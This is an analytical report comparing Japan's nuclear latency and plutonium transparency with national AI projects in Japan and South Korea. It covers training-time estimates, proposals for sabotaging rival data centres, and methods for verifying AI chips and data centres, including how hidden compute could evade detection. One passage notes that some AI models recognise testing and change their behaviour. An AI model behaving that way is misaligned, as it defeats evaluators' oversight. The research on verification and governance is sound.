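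Japan's best answer is the IAEA's broader conclusion, which directly addresses whether anyone diverted nuclear material or ran a hidden nuclear programme. Kaifu went further and said there was "no issue related to nuclear proliferation regarding Japan". The IAEA's conclusion cannot support that claim, because it covers only a past year and does not rule out hedging.

China's proposed remedy does little about its main complaint, which is Japan's intent. More frequent inspections might raise the chance of catching a diversion, especially once Rokkasho starts, but they would reveal nothing more about a future cabinet's decisions. China's proposal that the IAEA consider what states say is also awkward. A politician's speech could reasonably lead inspectors to look harder for weapons-related work, but if speeches alone decided how often inspectors came, every quarrel between governments could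 become a quarrel about inspections.

Japan is right that China has stopped reporting, and the gap matters more as China's programme grows. *China likely started operation of its second CFR-600 breeder reactor* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the reactor, a type that can produce plutonium, probably began trial operation that autumn without an official announcement. Analysts checked satellite images for heat from its cooling water, but it shares an outlet with another reactor, so they could not tell from the temperature which one was running. In Japan, by contrast, anyone can look up how much fresh fuel is waiting at a reactor.

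China's silence makes its appeal for "open, transparent and effective measures" harder to take at face value, though it does not show that Japan's stock is the right size. Gregory Kulacki, who works on East Asia for the Union of Concerned Scientists, makes this criticism in *Nuclear Injustice in New York* (2026) and writes that Chinese officials refuse to comment on why they stopped reporting. He also accuses Japan of hypocrisy about disarmament. Mark Goodman, a former US State Department official, called China's working paper "atrocious" in a comment on Elbahtimy (2026), *The 2026 NPT Review Conference*.

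A change in Japan's own wording could give a suspicious reader reason to doubt its commitment. In November 2025, Japan's mission in Vienna said that the government "steadfastly upholds" the non-nuclear principles "as a fundamental policy". In May and June 2026, Kitano and Kaifu said that Japan "observes" them "as policy guidelines". The change may only reflect translation, and Takaichi herself had already used the weaker phrase in November. But her government was reviewing the principles, so Beijing could fairly ask whether the softer wording was deliberate.

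### Why China complained

Japan's transparency may never have persuaded China. Japan has had an Additional Protocol since 1999, and the IAEA has concluded for every year since 2003 that all of Japan's nuclear material remained in peaceful use, but China still asks for more inspection.

Between the two campaigns, the facts that inspectors and accountants can establish became more reassuring. Japan's total plutonium stock fell from 47.1 tonnes at the end of 2013 to 44.4 tonnes at the end of 2024, and the part held in Japan fell from 10.8 tonnes to 8.6. The weapons-grade research plutonium left the country. Yet China's demands grew. It first asked for the return of some material and an explanation of the rest, and later for special inspections and caution about nuclear trade. The size of the stock might help explain the first campaign, because the total peaked at about 47.9 tonnes at the end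 of 2015. It cannot explain why China asked for more in 2026, when the stock was about 3.5 tonnes below that peak.

By 2026, relations between China and Japan had worsened, and so had Japan's political signals. This is equally consistent with two explanations. Transparency may have persuaded China only while relations were good, or China's complaints may be mainly political and reveal little about its private estimates. The item on Fukushima water supports the political explanation, because that water has nothing to do with nuclear weapons. So does China's failure to publish its own figures.

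The complaints are poor evidence of private fear, as an invented example shows. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that Chinese officials are seriously worried about a Japanese bomb. During a bitter quarrel, worried officials would complain 95% of the time, but unworried ones would still complain 85% of the time because the subject embarrasses Japan. A complaint then raises the observer's estimate only to about 53%.

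Suppose that in a calm year worried officials would complain only 30% of the time, to avoid spoiling good relations, and unworried officials 5% of the time. A complaint would then raise the estimated probability that officials are worried from 50% to about 86%, and silence would lower it to about 42%. Chinese statements from calm periods are therefore better evidence of whether officials are worried than the angry statements of 2014 and 2026, which came during wider disputes.

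A government can use an issue politically and still be sincerely worried about it. The unnamed official called for a Japanese bomb, and Japan holds enough separated plutonium for more than a thousand weapons. A Chinese planner could find both facts alarming while seeing a diplomatic opportunity in them.

Not all Chinese specialists treat a Japanese bomb as imminent. In January 2026, Wang Zhen, a professor at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, separated Japan's intent from its capability in *Nukes Won't Make Japan Safer* (Wang, 2026), much as Western analysts do. He saw virtually no obstacle to Japan getting the material for a bomb, but thought its constitution and domestic opposition set a high bar for a political decision to build one. This is calmer than the official line that the threat had become "a reality". But Wang was writing for foreign readers and trying to persuade Japan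 that a bomb would make it less safe, so his article does not show what the government thinks.

Published figures also gave China material to use against Japan, whatever China privately believed. Besides the footnote on plutonium, a Chinese report drew on public information from the Japan Atomic Energy Agency about Joyo, an experimental fast reactor. From 1978 until a design change in 1994, Joyo had a zone for breeding plutonium that could technically have produced weapons-grade material, according to EurAsian Times (2026). Asked in August about the summer's poll, which showed strong support for the non-nuclear principles, Lin told Tokyo to listen to its people. Xinhua's *China urges Japanese authorities to stop playing with fire* (2026) reported that the poll also found 77% opposed to hosting American weapons under nuclear sharing.

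Greater secrecy would have denied China these arguments, but it would probably have caused Japan serious problems. Without an official total, critics could have offered their own estimates, and Japan would have had to either let them stand or release figures under pressure. Because Japan had published its total, the two governments argued about what 44.4 tonnes meant, not whether the figure was right. Outsiders could also see where China claimed more in its text than its footnote supported. Still, accurate figures did not stop China from exaggerating how close Japan was to a bomb, and by August it hardly needed them.

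The political explanation, together with this effect of open figures, best accounts for China's public conduct. Whether transparency ever lowered China's private estimate remains unknown. American intelligence papers from 1974 and 1982 show what Washington's analysts thought about Japan, but no comparable Chinese papers are public. The most useful papers would be estimates from just before and after Japan accepted the Additional Protocol, or from 2014 to 2016, when the research plutonium left Japan. Japan could also test China's concern by offering the timetable that China asked for. If Beijing then stopped complaining about the timetable, as it seems to have stopped complaining about the research plutonium, at least part of its concern would look genuine.

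### South Korea's claim to equal treatment

China says that Japan should have less plutonium, while South Koreans more often complain that their own country cannot do what Japan does.

The contrast between Japan and South Korea was especially sharp in the early 1990s. In January 1992 the two Koreas signed a declaration promising not to possess reprocessing or enrichment plants, a promise North Korea later broke. Less than a year after the signing, the Akatsuki Maru delivered its plutonium to Japan with American consent. South Korean critics began to speak of "nuclear sovereignty", meaning the right to make the same fuel-cycle choices as Japan.

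South Korea has reasons to demand the same right to reprocess as Japan even if it does not fear a Japanese bomb. It has a large nuclear industry, imports its uranium and is running short of space for used fuel, so it can make much the same case for reprocessing as Japan. Many Koreans also resent a rule that gives their former colonial ruler a privilege they lack. But fear could lead to the same demand, because a government that expected Japan to build a bomb might want the means to follow quickly.

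A South Korea that feared Japan's nuclear latency would want Japan to cut its plutonium stock or accept more inspection, while one that mainly wanted equality would seek the same rights for itself and leave Japan's alone. Its long-running effort to win American consent looks more like a bid for equality. At the NPT conference on 4 May, China attacked Japan's plutonium policy. Later in the same meeting, South Korea's delegate used a right of reply to condemn Russia's military cooperation with North Korea and did not mention Japan. One short speech is weak evidence, and South Korea may also have avoided the subject because it needs Japan's help against North Korea.

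Opinion polls don't show clearly whether South Koreans want nuclear weapons because of Japan. In a 2022 survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, 71% of South Koreans wanted their country to have its own nuclear weapons. These supporters cited threats other than North Korea as their main reason more often than they cited North Korea. Those other threats could include Japan, but they could equally mean China. Support for a South Korean bomb also doesn't show that people fear a Japanese one. Pollsters could learn more by asking how likely people think Japan is to build a bomb and whether inspections in Japan affect their answer.

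South Korea has made some progress towards parity with Japan. Its 2015 nuclear agreement with the United States allowed certain research on used fuel and created a joint commission through which it could seek approval for low-level enrichment. It did not give South Korea the advance consent to reprocess that Japan has had since 1988. In November 2025 the two governments announced that Washington had approved South Korean nuclear-powered submarines and supported a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, though that support is still less than the long-term permission Japan has.

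As South Korea gets closer to that permission, it may attract the same suspicion. At the May meeting, Russia complained of the "continued nuclearization" of both South Korea and Japan, according to the United Nations transcript. South Korea would also start with a weaker record than Japan because its scientists carried out undeclared experiments up to 2000.

More openness from Japan can't satisfy South Korea's claim to equal treatment, and may even strengthen it. If inspections and published accounts make reprocessing acceptable in Japan, South Korea can offer the same and ask to be allowed to reprocess too.

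## What latent AI capability is and how it differs from plutonium

Japan and South Korea are funding large national AI projects, which could one day raise the same kind of questions as their nuclear industries. Latent AI capability is the chips, electricity, data, existing models and skilled people that a state could use to quickly build a far stronger AI system than it has. Like nuclear latency, it describes what a country could do and doesn't imply that the country intends to do it.

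Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026), in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, urge Europe to acquire this capability deliberately. They call it "AI latency" and name Japan as the clearest example of nuclear latency. They argue that Europe cannot afford to compete with the strongest American and Chinese systems, but should be able to build a "good enough" model if it lost access to them in a crisis.

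Under their plan, European engineers would practise adapting open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download and run. Governments would pay for shared computing centres and data, get used to switching between AI suppliers, and agree in advance on what counts as an emergency. The plan resembles keeping spare factory capacity that a country can turn to weapons production in wartime.

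This would be a form of hedging against emergencies such as sudden export restrictions and the loss of access to online AI services. American companies provide many of the best services, so Europe would partly be hedging against the United States, its ally.

Ward-Jackson and McBride base their case for AI latency almost entirely on resilience. They add that it would help with deterrence, but they do not consider how a rival would see a group of American allies preparing to build powerful AI at short notice.

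### Why a rival might care

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says that states may eventually build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that did so might be able to dominate every other state if it controlled the system, or might endanger them all if it lost control. A rival would therefore have a strong motive to stop the project before it succeeded.

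They argue that stopping it would also be fairly easy, because large data centres are vulnerable. A rival could start by spying, then secretly corrupt a model's training. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's computers or power supply and, as a last resort, use missiles. If every government knows that its rivals can do this, none should dare to bid for dominance. The proposal is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, but it relies on preventive sabotage rather than retaliation.

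The proposal is mostly about the United States and China, but it could also apply to an American ally, because a rival would act on its estimate of the danger, whoever owned the data centre. China might also see Japanese or South Korean chips as a reserve for the United States to use. The ally's friends might worry too; Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that even allies would have reason for grave concern if a state let AI systems design their successors with little human oversight.

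An open attack on Japan or South Korea would risk war with the United States, so covert sabotage seems more likely. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND, Karl Mueller explains that threats of retaliation work poorly against an attacker who expects not to be identified. He lists reassurance, including greater transparency, among the other ways to discourage such attacks.

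*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) raises a serious objection to the sabotage proposal. Governments would have to judge a rival's progress largely from its chips and data centres, which are a poor guide. A country might buy many chips for a national cloud computing service, and a rival might mistake this for a race to superintelligence and attack. The rival could also miss a better algorithm that needed few chips. Arnold gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 because it had cost much less to develop than comparable American models.

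Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal, and that inspections and clearer warnings would help. This is a fair defence of the proposal, but it does little to reassure a country whose harmless project a rival has misread. An American ally with a large new data centre could easily be in that position.

### What Japan and South Korea plan to build

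Japan has committed up to 1 trillion yen (about $6.2 billion) over five years for a SoftBank-led consortium to develop a national AI model, partly to rely less on American and Chinese AI (Chen, 2026, *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative*). The developer appears to be Noetra, whose 44 investors include SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda. NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026) describes plans for a large computing centre and for models that will control robots as well as process text, images and sound.

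According to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026), South Korea will invest 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) in a model meant to compete with the leading Chinese open models. Private partners must match the government's money. The science ministry says the project will also address national security needs. A suspicious neighbour could quote that statement, just as China quoted Japanese politicians on nuclear weapons.

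| | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Chips planned | About 27,500 Nvidia Rubin | 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin |
| Public money | Up to 1 trillion yen over five years | 4.7 trillion won, of which 3.9 trillion is for chips |
| Timetable | Construction from April 2027, operation from June 2028 | Programme begins in March 2027 |

South Korea's existing national project is much smaller. It began in 2025 with the aim of reaching at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). Three teams are still competing. For the second half of 2026, the government promised them about 1,000 chips, apparently for each team, at a total cost of about 120 billion won (안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*). The government expects to choose two finalists in February (Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track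 AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*), and each is due to have 1,000 chips throughout 2027.

These figures cover only the national projects. A rival would also want to know how many chips private companies in each country own, because a government in a hurry could rent or requisition them. Japan's published plutonium total, by contrast, includes plutonium owned by power companies.

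### How long an AI breakout would take

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. If a government knows how many operations it needs, it can estimate the training time:

training time in seconds = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it achieves in practice. It is well below 100%, partly because chips spend time waiting for data from one another.

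Suppose a state wants to train a model using 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier AI models. It has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and achieves 40% utilisation. The chips together perform 4 × 10^18 useful operations a second, so training takes 25 million seconds, or about 289 days. With 100,000 chips, it takes about 29 days.

Better algorithms shorten these times without new chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a year later developers could get the same result with about a sixth of the operations.

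| Chips | Training time now | Time for the same result a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 289 days | 48 days |
| 27,500 | 105 days | 18 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 5 days |

The assumed speed is roughly that of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. The Rubin chips that Japan and South Korea plan to use are several times faster. If they were four times as fast and efficiency stayed at today's level, South Korea's 10,000 chips would need about 72 days and Japan's 27,500 about 26 days.

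Algorithmic progress makes it hard to set a safe limit on chips. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, 10,000 chips could do a year from now what takes 60,000 today, and two years from now what takes 360,000. The IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kg, and in ten years that will still be about enough for one bomb. But the strongest AI models elsewhere would also improve, so a result that looks alarming this year might look ordinary in a year or two. Whether a rival should worry depends on whether it fears what a model can do or the model's lead over others.

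### What the training estimate leaves out

The calculation assumes that the state already has a competent team with a tested design and that nothing goes wrong. The IAEA's conversion times for plutonium assume similar preparation.

Skill may matter more than another few thousand chips. In August 2026 South Korea's government eliminated the startup Motif from its national AI model competition, although Motif's model scored highest among the four remaining teams on an index that combines many tests. Motif scored 47, Upstage 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG 31, according to *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026). A vice minister said Motif had a small research staff, so an observer who ranked the teams by size could have badly misjudged their capability.

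A state also needs good training data, and South Korea has set aside 800 billion won for it. After the main training run, developers use post-training to teach the model to follow instructions, use tools and solve hard problems. They may also need many smaller experiments before and after the main run. All this could add months to the estimate.

Existing models could cut the time a state needs to build an AI capability to almost nothing. The state might download an open-weight model and adapt it, as Ward-Jackson and McBride recommend, or steal a stronger one from a foreign company. Either way, it would skip the most expensive training. Japan's separated plutonium gives it a similar head start, but few other countries have such a stock, while any country can download a published model.

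The calculation also leaves out what happens after training. To use the model, a state must run it, which engineers call inference, and the number of copies it can run depends on its chips. A few copies might help a small team of hackers, while thousands running day and night might do the work of a large research institute. So a state that stole a model in an afternoon could still need a large data centre to get much military or economic power from it.

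For these reasons, 289 days is an estimate only of how long the chips would need for one training run, not a minimum or a maximum.

### Chips, models and plutonium

Plutonium is a poor analogy for AI as a whole. It has something in common with chips, but much less with a trained model.

| Question | Separated plutonium | AI chips | Trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors count it? | Yes, by weight, with some error | Yes, one by one | They can count known copies |
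| Can someone copy it? | No | No, factories must make each one | Yes, almost for free |
| Can a state hide it? | With difficulty | A small number easily, a huge data centre hardly at all | Very easily |
| Does civilian use look different from threatening use? | Often, once it is in reactor fuel | Rarely | Rarely |
| Is there an agreed line between latent and actual? | Yes, a nuclear weapon | No | No |

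Chips are in one respect easier to account for than the plutonium in a reprocessing plant, because inspectors can count them one by one, as they do fuel assemblies. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want governments to track chips much as they track material for nuclear weapons, though mainly to keep the chips from terrorists and hostile small states.

The number of chips a country has is only an indirect measure of what its AI can do. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that proposals for an "IAEA for AI" fail on this point. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but AI capabilities have no physical equivalent. A tester who gets a model to plan a cyberattack has shown that it can, but if the model fails, the tester may have asked in the wrong way. Some models can also tell when someone is testing them and change their behaviour, so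 even full access to a model may not show how it would behave in use.

The best reply is that training a very strong model from scratch takes a lot of chips and electricity, which are still physical. An accurate count of both would give a rival a rough ceiling on how much training a country could do in a given time. This is useful, but it answers a narrower question than Rost's. It is closer to knowing how much plutonium Japan has than to knowing whether Japan has a bomb, and the ceiling rises as algorithms improve.

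Plutonium accounts work because removing 8 kg leaves the plant with 8 kg less. Copying an AI model leaves the original in place, so a similar inventory would not reveal the copy. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter and would fit on a portable drive.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn make this point more broadly in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Control of nuclear technology depends on scarce materials that suppliers can withhold. They write that computing power is AI's closest equivalent, but knowledge and software spread freely, and large-scale smuggling of advanced chips to China has reportedly continued despite tight controls.

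The largest data centres are hard to hide. Hendrycks and Khoja note that those used for the strongest models are so big and give off so much heat that a state could not easily put them underground. Smaller ones are easier to hide. If each chip needs about 1.4 kW, including cooling and networking, 100,000 chips draw 140 MW, about as much as a small power station produces, while 10,000 draw 14 MW, as much as many ordinary data centres and factories use. A state could also split the work among several sites, or rent chips abroad until the host country noticed and cut it off.

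A 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that non-proliferation is easier for nuclear technology than for AI because only nuclear technology has a sharp line between civil and military programmes. The article puts reprocessing on the military side and says it has no peaceful purpose. But Japan has a civil reprocessing programme, so the nuclear line is less sharp than the article suggests.

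The line between civilian and military use is clearer for plutonium than for anything in AI. Inspectors can see when plutonium has gone into reactor fuel, but a data centre can serve hospitals in the morning and train a hacking system in the afternoon with no change to the building. A rival therefore learns very little about Japan's intentions from news that it is buying 27,500 chips, because a government interested only in robots would buy them just as readily as one with a secret military plan.

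In the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why inspections would not easily reveal what an AI system is for. Inspecting a nuclear power plant reveals little about a country's other military forces. To learn an AI system's purpose, however, inspectors might need its algorithms, its training data and details of how the army or a company uses it, which are the secrets its owners most want to protect. As a partial remedy, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments make military AI recognisable, for instance by running it on separate hardware.

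The line between latent and actual capability is clearer for nuclear weapons than for AI. A country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and the NPT forbids most countries to build one. Even people who disagree about Japan's breakout time agree that breakout would mean building a nuclear weapon. Horowitz and Kahn point out that the value of AI increases by degrees, so no single model marks the moment when a country has "gone AI". Japan's planned model will be a working product from the start, and each later version may be somewhat more useful to an army than the last.

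Hendrycks and colleagues offer one possible line, the point at which AI systems develop their successors without human researchers. This is more precise than "superintelligence", but AI already helps people do this research, and outsiders may struggle to tell when it has become fully automated. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, argues that the sabotage proposal's limits on AI development are unclear and that governments could not monitor them.

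A limit on training compute would be easier to define, though algorithmic progress would slowly weaken it. No treaty sets such a limit, so a large training run in Japan or South Korea would not break any international commitment. Inspectors in Japan check a declaration that all nuclear material is in peaceful use. Before anyone could check a similar declaration about an ally's AI, the ally's government would have to decide which uses of its chips it was willing to rule out.

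## Declaring and inspecting AI chips and data centres

Suppose an allied government makes that decision and promises not to train any model above a certain size without telling other governments first. No inspection system for such promises exists yet, but researchers have proposed most of its parts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals and groups the methods by three tasks: keeping declared data centres within the rules, tracking new chips, and finding hidden capacity.

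Inspectors would first need a threshold, the amount of computing at which a country could break its promise. Four of the eight proposals set an outright limit on training compute, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025), a draft treaty, is the strictest. It would ban training above 10^24 operations and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips) outside a monitored site. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations. The national projects planned in Japan and South Korea would far exceed the 16-chip limit, so both would need monitoring from the first day.

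### Keeping declared data centres within the rules

The simplest method is a register in which the operator lists every AI chip it holds, with its type, serial number and location. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how inspectors could check the list. They would pick serial numbers at random, ask the operator to produce those chips, and confirm that each one is there and that nobody has tampered with it. They would also count the chips in the server rooms, in case some are missing from the list, and compare the building with its drawings to look for hidden rooms.

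Inspectors could start doing this now. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) adds security cameras, so that chips inspectors have counted cannot be removed unnoticed. The register reveals each data centre's size and location, but not its models or data. Location is still sensitive, because a rival could use the list to choose targets for sabotage. Baker points out that nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear plants are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they based nuclear weapons.

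A register shows where the chips are, but not what they have been used for. Checking their use, known as workload verification, is much harder.

Inspectors can use electricity meters as a rough check on how a data centre uses its chips. A large training run draws a lot of power steadily for weeks, and meter readings put a ceiling on how much work the chips could have done. The readings reveal little about the work itself, which protects the operator's secrets but limits what inspectors learn. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates power monitoring as usable now for coarse detection. But inspectors cannot tell AI training from a climate simulation by power alone, and nobody has published a false-alarm rate. Software that combines power readings with network traffic and chip activity has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but those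 tests took place in cooperative data centres. Nobody has systematically tried the software on an operator disguising its work.

Inspectors could also ask the operator to explain how it used its chips, which researchers call compute accounting:

unexplained chip-days = number of chips × days − chip-days explained by checked records

If the unexplained computing time is too short for a forbidden training run, the operator has kept its promise. This unexplained time is the nearest thing in AI to the material unaccounted for at a plutonium plant. The test works only if inspectors can trust the operator's records, and the most thorough way to check those is to rerun some of the work. The operator saves copies of the model at intervals during training, along with the code and data. Inspectors choose one stretch at random, repeat it from the saved copy at its start, and see whether the result matches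 the next saved copy.

Rerunning gives strong evidence, because false records would have to produce the right result when somebody else ran them, but it also exposes the developer's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart therefore want the reruns to take place in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, which they admit would be difficult to achieve. The method is also still at the research stage. The same calculation does not always give exactly the same answer twice, and researchers still need tests for data and code designed to fool a partial rerun.

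*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to inspect a data centre while exposing less of its data. A device on the cables at the edge of the data centre would compute a short digital fingerprint, or hash, of everything that goes in or out. The inspector would receive only the fingerprints, but could later pick some and require the operator to send the original data to a secure facility to check that it matches them. If one record in 1,000 were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however much data had passed through.

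The device would make it hard to send the results of secret work out of the building over the cables, though it would not reveal the work itself. Both sides could watch its output through passive optical splitters, so neither would have to trust a processor made by the other. The device exists only as a design, but Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small engineering team. Inspectors would also have to check that the building had no other connections.

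Data centre staff may be the most immediately useful source of information about violations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely separate layers of verification. Three rely on equipment built into the chips or attached to them, most of which still needs development and testing. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work, which need no new technology. Their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. News of a violation might leak quickly from a large commercial project but not from a small team of officials. Staff could also disclose trade secrets, so Baker and colleagues want whistleblowing to be private and narrow in scope.

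Koopmanschap and Barten are fairly optimistic about declared sites because inspectors have a last resort. If they cannot establish what some chips are doing, the operator can switch those chips off and the inspectors can confirm that they stay off. That might suit a treaty meant to stop dangerous AI, but it would be a disruptive way for an ally to provide reassurance if its companies and hospitals were using the same chips.

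### Tracking new chips

A chip register soon goes out of date unless inspectors also know about new deliveries. Advanced chips are easier to track than most goods because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, that SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are the only producers of the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and that ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines.

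The leading proposals would have the factory record each AI chip when it is made, and each later holder report receiving it, until the chip reaches a declared data centre. Inspectors would compare the buyer's register with the maker's records. They could also put instruments on the production machines and watch the factory exits, so the maker could not understate its output. The records would reveal how many chips each buyer bought, which is commercially sensitive but much less so than a model.

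Public estimates already come close to a world total. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI assigned about 78% of leading AI chips (15.7 million of 20.2 million) to specific companies. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China as a group and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates total sales and divides them among buyers using company accounts, analysts' figures and news reports, rather than following 15.7 million individual chips. Its estimates show who owns the chips, not who uses them or where they are, and its figures for China leave out smuggled chips. An inspector would need the manufacturers' delivery records, with serial numbers.

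Chips might eventually report their own location by answering messages from servers in known places. The delay in each reply would limit how far away the chip could be. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip would put the chip at most 1,500 km away. This would reveal only a rough position. Scher and Thiergart warn that the chip must protect the secret key that identifies it, since anyone who extracted the key could answer in its place. They expect this to require better chip security than exists today.

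The system would have to begin with a census of chips already sold, because tracking new chips would miss them. It would also rely heavily on companies in the United States and friendly countries. Two of the three memory makers are South Korean, so South Korea would be helping to run a system partly meant to monitor it.

### Finding hidden capacity

The search for hidden capacity starts with large buildings and heavy electricity use. Epoch AI looks for data centres in news reports, building permits, company documents and satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located facilities holding 15% of the world's leading AI chips. That share seems to date from November 2025, when Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* listed 13 American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. By September 2026, its coverage had grown to an estimated 44% of global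 AI computing power at 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The increase shows that a small group can find much more if it keeps looking, although most of the owners were not trying to hide their sites.

Satellites reliably reveal data centres that draw more than about 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, because their cooling equipment is conspicuous. A data centre of that size can fit into about 2,000 square metres but needs rows of cooling towers or large chillers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and a hundred H100s fit in a shipping container.

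The 10 MW limit is uncertain because it comes from one small study of an image-recognition program, which found every larger data centre in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies with better images may be able to find smaller sites. But a government could make a site harder to find by hiding it, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that hidden sites with even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out.

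Electricity records can narrow the search if power companies cooperate. But the number of sites to check rises quickly when the search includes smaller data centres. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, not counting the factories and cold stores that also use power day and night.

Better algorithms make this worse. The table shows how many H100s a country would need to get the result of a 10^26-operation training run within a year, under the same assumptions as the earlier breakout calculation.

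| When training starts | H100s needed | What a satellite could pick out |
|---|---|---|
| Now | About 7,900 | Probably large cooling equipment |
| A year later | About 1,300 | Ordinary commercial chillers |
| Two years later | About 220 | Very little |

The other two tasks, monitoring declared chips and tracking new ones, also become more expensive as the threshold falls, because more people own enough chips to matter, but inspectors can still do both at any threshold. Only the search for hidden sites depends on a physical trace that gets fainter as the threshold falls. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that this search will fail first, leaving inspectors to monitor only the computing power that governments choose to show them.

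Aarne and Petrie (2025) are less worried in *Part III* of a series on secure AI hardware. They argue that better algorithms also help whoever has the most chips, so the strongest models will still need large data centres, and governing those may be enough. This should reassure a rival that fears falling behind, but it is less reassuring to one that fears a particular ability, such as designing a weapon, which a small hidden cluster might reach a few years after the leaders.

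The most practical approach is to make the search necessary only once. If every new chip goes to a declared site, the only chips left to find are those sold before the system began, and they slowly become obsolete. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings.

### How far nuclear methods carry over

| AI method | Nearest nuclear method | Where the match breaks |
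|---|---|---|
| Chip register and serial-number checks | Plutonium accounts and item counts | Inspectors can count chips exactly, but the count does not show how anyone used them |
| Comparing buildings with drawings | Design verification | Hardly at all |
| Power and network measurement | Tank gauges and radiation detectors | Neutrons from curium help to locate plutonium, while a power reading fits many kinds of work |
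| Rerunning declared training | Analysing plant samples at Rokkasho | A plutonium sample gives away few secrets, and a training record gives away most of a developer's |
| Tracking chips from the factory | Export reports under the Additional Protocol | Far fewer companies make advanced chips than handle uranium and nuclear equipment |
| Satellite search | Satellite images and complementary access | Inspectors have no particles to collect when they arrive |

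The last difference may matter most. IAEA samples exposed South Korea's tiny plutonium experiment 15 years later. Baker finds no obvious equivalent for AI. Once a training run is over and the chips are back in ordinary use, swabbing the building's walls reveals nothing, and the owner controls the digital records.

Even with environmental sampling, nuclear inspectors have needed help to know where to look. Baker examined four countries where the IAEA investigated undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the agency learned of the facilities mainly from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it had special powers after the 1991 Gulf War. AI inspectors would probably depend on intelligence tips even more. A suspicious rival would therefore rely partly on its own spies, and if inspectors reported no hidden sites, that would add little to what the spies had already told it.

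### An illustration: inspecting one ally

The following invented example uses only methods that inspectors could apply now. It shows what inspectors would do and how much they could conclude.

An allied state has 40,000 AI chips, each about as fast as an H100. A national computing centre holds 25,000, a private company 10,000, and universities and small firms the other 5,000. The government promises to give notice before training any model with more than 10^25 operations.

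The state declares 40,000 chips by serial number and site, but the manufacturers' records show 40,600 delivered. The state can document that 450 of the missing 600 broke or went back to the supplier, which leaves 150 unexplained. With plutonium, inspectors would ask whether measurement error could account for the gap. Chips can be counted exactly, so either the paperwork is wrong or 150 chips are at an undeclared location.

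**The sample.** Inspectors then check whether the declared chips are really there. A version of Baker's formula gives the number they need to see:

chips to check = ln(1 − chance of detection) ÷ ln(1 − share of chips missing)

| Chips missing from the declared sites | Random checks for a 95% chance of noticing |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 119 |
| 100 | 1,197 |
| 16 | 7,488 |

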